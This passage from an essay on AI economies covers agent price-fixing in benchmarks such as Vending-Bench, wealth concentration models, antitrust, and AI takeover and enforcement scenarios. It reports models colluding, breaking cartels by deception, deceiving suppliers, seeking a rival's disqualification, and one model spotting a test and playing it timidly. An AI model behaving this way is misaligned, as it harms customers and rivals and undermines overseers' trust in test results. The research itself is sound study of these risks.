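Rules can also determine how agents rank in wealth. In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a public simulation with tens of thousands of agents, in which the better-paid occupations require education. More educated agents tended to be wealthier, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Human users could steer the agents, so the result partly reflects people's choices.

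### Price agreements and how they break

Competitors can also stay in business by agreeing not to compete. The clearest examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

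Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed in a July 2026 round. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result against competitors, but Andon Labs lists that figure as the model's average when running a machine alone.

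All three models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the experiment. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it. When Opus 5 matched Sol's price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, but management never intervened.

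Suppose the three machines sell a total of 90 bottles a day. At $2.15, each sells 30 and makes $19.50. If one seller charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it makes $57.60 that day, a gain of about $38. If its rivals match the price the next day, it makes $19.20 a day from then on, only 30 cents less than under the agreement, and those losses would take about four months to cancel the gain. But if the rivals started a price war that cut the price to $1.60, each seller would make $3 a day, and the losses would cancel the gain within three days. An agreement is therefore more likely to last if its members expect severe retaliation.

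The tendency to collude varies between models and between versions of the same model. Across the five Arena runs in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than previous models. Its successor, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

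The pattern had changed again two months after the July round, when none of the three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded in any of four games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three still deceived their suppliers, so refusing to collude wasn't a sign of general honesty.

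Anthropic found collusion in a simpler pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they bought wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this setup, called Bertrand competition, sellers should undercut one another until prices fall almost to cost, provided customers always buy from the cheapest seller. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

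Public prices don't always help sellers collude. When Chiu and colleagues let freelance agents see the previous round's winning bids, the agents undercut one another and spent less time training. A mixture of models might collude less, since Anthropic links collusion to how similarly its agents behave, but it can still collude, as the July agreement between three different models shows.

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because language models can be poor traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated a classic experiment in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers should settle on a price of $2.00 and make six trades a round. By the fifth round, the average price was $2.24 among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents and $1.82 among GPT-5.4 agents. The GPT-5.4 agents made only two to four trades a round, partly because they kept improving their own offers by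 a cent instead of accepting the other side's. The explicit agreements in Anthropic's and Andon Labs' experiments are therefore stronger evidence of collusion than high or matching prices.

### How collusion can protect weaker sellers

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, sell the same drink, which costs them $1.40, $1.50 and $1.60 a bottle. If they compete, A can charge $1.49, take every customer and eventually drive out the other two. If they agree to charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, even C makes 55 cents a bottle and stays in business. Each then has a third of the market, so the concentration index is 3,333, the same as for three equal sellers that compete fiercely.

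Customers pay 66 cents more for each bottle when the sellers collude. If AI controllers colluded in the same way against everyone else, several could stay in business while jointly taking a growing share of the economy. The economy would still be plural, but customers would benefit little from having a choice of seller.

Agents can also collude by dividing up products or customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave agents several products to sell, and the agents came to specialise in different ones without being told to collude. Dividing a market reduces niche overlap, much as two of Gause's *Paramecium* species reduced theirs by feeding in different parts of the tube. But each of those species had an advantage in its own part of the tube, whereas a seller that has only agreed to stay out of a rival's market can enter it whenever that becomes profitable.

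A cartel doesn't guarantee stable coexistence. If a fire destroyed most of C's machines, C could rebuild only if A kept the price high and left it some customers. A might decide to drive C out of business instead.

High prices also attract new sellers, since anyone who could buy bottles for $1.50 would have good reason to sell them for $2.10. Anthropic's game and the Arena rounds had a fixed set of sellers, so their cartels never faced this threat. In a real market, a cartel would have to bring newcomers into the agreement, drive them out or keep them from getting supplies.

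### Why one agent seldom took everything

| Experiment | Competitors | Length | Equal share | Leader's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-Bench | 20 | 6 steps | 5% | 10% |
| Freelance jobs | 10 | 100 rounds | 10% | 15% |
| Vending machines, July | 3 | 1 simulated year | 33% | 42% |
| Vending machines, September | 3 | 1 simulated year | 33% | 40% |
| Qian's betting market | 3 | 40 rounds | 33% | at least 99.9% |

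Qian's agents bet their wealth in every round, so a better forecaster could quickly take everything its rivals had. In the other markets, a competitor that fell behind usually kept most of what it owned. Freelance agents couldn't spend their earnings on anything that would help them win more work. Each vending business had its own machine and paid only $2 a day to keep it, so a business could survive on very few sales.

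Market-Bench also ran for only six steps. To go from 5% to 99% of the wealth in that time, a retailer would have to multiply its wealth relative to its rivals by 3.5 at every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about 3% a step on Gemini 2.5 Flash. At that rate, it would have needed about 140 steps to reach 99%.

The agents in these markets couldn't run more copies of themselves, buy a better model or seize a rival's assets, all of which could help a leader extend its lead. They also faced no new entrants, which could have reduced that lead. The three model copies that sabotaged one another's work in Anthropic's experiment could use force, but they had no wealth to gain or lose. So the experiments may overstate or understate how plural an AI economy would be.

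Some models also recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that its suppliers and customers were fake, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. A model that thinks its rivals are imaginary might compete more timidly or more ruthlessly than it would in a real market.

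Experiments with real businesses avoid that problem, but the businesses are still too small to be informative. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each AI invents a business and sells to real customers, and the one that earns the largest profit wins. The first ventures on its list had made at most four sales each and lost between $18 and $503.

### An experiment that could produce a winner

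A better experiment might start with 50 controllers, each with some chips, some cash and one agent. The agents would earn money from several kinds of work and pay for the computing they used. The cost of computing could affect who wins. In Vending-Bench, GPT-6 Sol's score was 93% of the larger GPT-6 Astra's, but a simulated year cost $104 in fees for Sol and $810 for Astra.

Controllers could spend their profits on more chips, more copies, retraining or a better model, and they could buy one another's businesses. The experiment would run on isolated computers, where agents could also try to break into rivals' systems and take over their chips. New controllers would regularly enter with outside money. Researchers would record who owned every copy and keep all the agents' messages to detect secret agreements and hidden common ownership.

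An experiment to answer this question would have to run for hundreds of rounds, because small differences in growth take that long to produce a winner. Researchers would also have to repeat it many times, because luck could decide a single run.

The most useful part would be switching off one process at a time. Researchers would ban copying in some runs, and in others make theft impossible, stop new controllers from entering, or give every controller the same model. Partway through each run, they could cut one controller to 1% of all resources and see whether its share recovered, then repeat the test with several controllers at once. If small controllers recovered when copying was banned but not when it was allowed, for example, copying would be the likely reason they could no longer coexist with the leader.

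## What taxes, antitrust and market rules can change

Governments already restrain some of the processes that concentrate wealth, by taxing it, blocking mergers and forcing companies to deal with their rivals. Such rules might keep an AI economy plural even if it would otherwise end with one winner, provided they were strong enough and somebody could enforce them.

### How much redistribution is enough

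In the yard-sale model, where agents bet part of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin, one agent ends up with everything. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, add a tax and an advantage for the rich, each set by one number:

- τ is the rate of redistribution. Every agent pays a fraction τ of its wealth each year, and all agents receive equal shares of the proceeds.
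- ζ is the advantage of the rich. It tilts each coin toss towards the richer agent, by more when the gap in wealth is larger. For a very rich agent whose rivals still hold most of the wealth, ζ is roughly the yearly growth rate that its better odds produce.

In *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, the richest agent's share c changes at the rate

c(ζ(1 − c) − τ)

The factor 1 − c appears because the richest agent can win only what others hold.

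If τ is 0.2 and ζ is 0.1, an agent that started with half of all wealth would gain 5% a year from its better odds and lose 20% to the tax, so its share would shrink towards zero. If ζ is 0.4 instead, an agent with 1% of the wealth gains almost 40% a year and loses 20%. Its share reaches about 45% after 30 years and levels off at 50%, however many other agents there are. In general, the richest agent keeps a share of 1 − τ/ζ if ζ is greater than τ, and almost nothing if it isn't.

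A tax slightly below the threshold does little harm in this model. With the tax τ at 0.2 and the richer agent's edge ζ at 0.21, the richest agent ends up with about 5% of all wealth. But Boghosian and colleagues contrast this with a 2007 version in which the richer agent has the same edge however small the wealth gap. There, one agent ends up with everything once the tax falls below the threshold.

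The model has no production, so it leaves out how a tax could discourage investment, such as building data centres. Fast growth would also require a very high tax. By the same formula, if a controller grows 50 percentage points faster than its rivals, holding it to a tenth of all resources would take a wealth tax of 45% a year. A controller that doubled its resources every month would grow about 4,000-fold between annual tax bills.

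The government would also have to know who controls each agent. Suppose one controller secretly owns 951 of 1,000 equally rich agents, and every agent receives an equal share of the tax revenue. The controller would pay 95.1% of the tax and get 95.1% of the revenue back, so the tax would have no effect.

Redistribution takes more from an agent as the agent grows, and gives poor agents more than it takes from them. Stable coexistence requires this kind of self-limitation. A simple handicap lacks it, and so can't make rivals coexist if they use exactly the same resources.

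### Antitrust and merger control

Antitrust law can restrict mergers and tactics that shut rivals out. It does much less to limit growth, because a company in the US or the EU can legally become dominant by offering a better product. Regulators also usually look at one market at a time. A controller with 30% of every market would hold 30% of the economy without necessarily dominating any of them.

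The market for AI agents is already concentrated. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May. The French regulator found that entering this market is easier than training a model, but that companies then face many obstacles to expanding, including the difficulty of reaching users and the cost of running the agents.

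Merger rules can miss important deals. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would lock those developers into Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia promises to keep supporting other companies' hardware. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face falls below that threshold because its annual revenue is $150 million.

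Nvidia's earlier purchase of the start-up Run:ai also fell below the threshold, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026 on the review of that deal. A dominant AI controller could use the same gap to buy promising rivals before they earn much.

### Forced access to a rival's platform

Rules that force a company to open its platform can weaken network effects, much as connecting two telephone networks does. The EU used this remedy for AI assistants in 2026. Schrepel (2026) describes the case in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and other assistants had been answering users on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Until 15 October 2025, Meta didn't charge for their replies.

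Meta then banned rival assistants and later offered to readmit them for a fee. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered it to restore free access until the Commission's investigation ends or June 2029. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and objected that OpenAI and other huge companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for.

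The order is a temporary measure, meant to take effect sooner than a full investigation could finish. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) quotes the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, warning that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Even so, the order came almost eight months after the free terms ended. If capability doubled every three months, the leading agent would have become about six times as capable in that time.

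Regulators who force a company to open its platform also have to decide what it can charge for access. The Commission rejected Meta's claim that its fees restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. But Schrepel points out that no Commission order of this kind has set a price of zero before, and that the Commission hasn't settled what fee would be lawful. Companies that expect to lose the right to charge may decide not to open their platforms.

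Even with free access, the rival assistants would depend on Meta. The Autorité de la concurrence recommends open standards and encourages companies to let customers move their data and use different services together. Colville argues that competition restrains abuse when users can easily change agents. But easy switching could also reduce plurality, because most users might switch to the same slightly better agent.

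### Limits on compute

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting the resources available to all advanced AI projects, which would slow development and give people more time to coordinate. But slowing everyone equally wouldn't remove the leader's advantage. Capping the share of resources that any one party controls would limit concentration more directly. For example, if nobody could own more than 2% of the world's chips, there would have to be at least 50 owners.

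But a controller could hide its chips in front companies, and ten companies with 2% each would give it 20%. It could also pull ahead by using the same chips more efficiently. The rapid fall in costs that Roodman and Bye found suggests that a limit on chips wouldn't limit capability for long. A country that ignored the rule might outgrow those that obeyed it.

Established companies may also want limits that protect them from competition. In October 2026, AI companies sought a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. Law360 reported the administration's response in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies may sincerely want a slower pace, but they could use the same agreement to preserve their lead over newcomers.

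### Equal budgets and auctions

Tomašev and colleagues propose designing markets for agents instead of letting them emerge by accident. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data, tools and priority. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by an "envy test". The auction passes if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own.

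Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and the auction offers ten hours of computing and ten searches of a private database. One user mainly needs computing and the other mainly needs searches. If each spends all 100 credits on what they need, neither will want to swap, and the auction passes the test.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might still bid better or get more out of what it buys. People without agents would need to be represented some other way. Budgets would also be equal only at the start, so differences in growth could still compound. Tomašev and colleagues also consider issuing fresh credits, which would help if old credits expired. But if users could buy extra credits with dollars, they would bring their outside wealth into the auction.

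A separate currency could therefore protect equal budgets as well as contain crashes. But a completely sealed agent market would be useless, because agents have to do business with the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that no single party controls how closely the agent market and the wider economy are connected, so keeping them apart would require many parties to cooperate.

Some of their other proposals could help specialists. If one agent relied on three others to finish a job, a system for tracing contributions would give each a share of the credit. Reputation records and verifiable credentials would help customers trust an unfamiliar agent. Governments could also set up "mission economies", in which markets direct agents towards a shared public goal. These proposals could support many kinds of agent, but they wouldn't stop one controller from owning all the agents.

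### Making attacks less attractive

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also propose ways to discourage the use of force, such as making failure worse for an attacker. In the earlier example where an agent lost little by failing, it attacked if its chance of victory was above 17%. A guaranteed penalty of 100 units of utility for a failed attack would raise that threshold to 69%. If the agent expected to escape the penalty half the time, the threshold would be only 55%.

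They would also give defenders a head start, with software that automatically finds and fixes security flaws. They would keep agents unsure of their rivals' abilities and of who is ahead, but that secrecy could hide the information that tax authorities and antitrust regulators need. It could also make peace deals harder to reach.

More AI projects, or more varied ones, could also make a single winner less likely, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less sure that this would make people safer. More projects would make it harder to avoid building dangerous AIs, or to detect and disable them. If the AIs were more varied, developers might also be unable to use the same method to align them all with human interests.

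Penalties won't deter an attacker that is confident of winning, because it could disable whoever was supposed to punish it.

### Who restrains the enforcer

Enforcing any of these rules takes enough power to overrule the strongest controller. If power depends only on resources, everyone else combined can't overrule a leader who holds more than half of them, so the rules have to take effect before the leader reaches that share.

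An enforcer that could always win, set taxes and allocate resources everywhere would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It might preserve thousands of independent controllers, but anyone who captured it would have power over them all. A dominant agent could try to capture it by lobbying, hiring its staff or supplying the AI that its inspectors use.

The winner could also end up enforcing the rules. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI would by default decide whom that AGI obeys. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a world government in practice. A private company is less likely to become one than a government project, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. The argument depends on a fast and highly concentrated intelligence explosion, and Forethought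 describes the note as work in progress.

One response is to divide power among several enforcers. If the first AGI project might become a world government, Forethought would prefer a coalition of democratic countries to run it under a temporary agreement. Each country's voting power would be fixed, so none could take control by creating millions of digital citizens.

Dividing power among several enforcers helps if they are hard to capture together. Suppose a dominant agent has a 20% chance of capturing any given enforcer. If there are five, and three must agree before they can act, the agent needs to capture three to block them. Its chance is about 6% if the captures are independent. But if all five rely on the same AI model and the agent can capture them through it, the chance returns to 20%.

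Votes also matter little if one member can ignore them. If all the coalition's chips were in one country, the other members would have to rely on that country to obey the votes. To divide power effectively, members would therefore need separate data centres and AI systems as well as separate votes. Forethought notes that other countries might get access to a leading country's AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

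Separate enforcers also work better for some rules than for others. Companies will often abandon a large merger if either the US or the EU forbids it, so the stricter regulator decides. But a controller may be able to escape stricter taxes and compute limits by moving to the most lenient country.

### Whether one authority would be better than many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. If each had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them. Among 50, an average of five would, and if their chances were independent, there would be a 99.5% chance of at least one. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do.

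But AIs trained by the same method might all share human values or all lack them. Even if five shared those values, they might be unable to protect people from the other 45. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that persistent conflict among AIs could kill people who had no part in it.

Competition also has economic benefits. Bologa cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who warn that market power in AI can lower displaced workers' wages and raise the price of AI. Ribera has argued that competition reduces risk too, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

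The best argument for a single authority is that it could end wars, arms races and the overuse of shared resources. It wouldn't have to be a dictatorship, and Forethought argues that avoiding dictatorship matters much more than including every country. Going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending it to all 8 billion multiplies that number by only 80.

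The choice also depends on how long people expect to live with it. Suppose a plural world has a 2% chance each year of a war that ruins everything, while a single authority has a 50% chance of being good and keeping the peace forever. The plural world is more likely to be in good shape for the first 34 years, and the single authority after that. If a good authority also had a 1% chance each year of becoming permanently corrupt, the plural world would have the better odds for the first 68 years.
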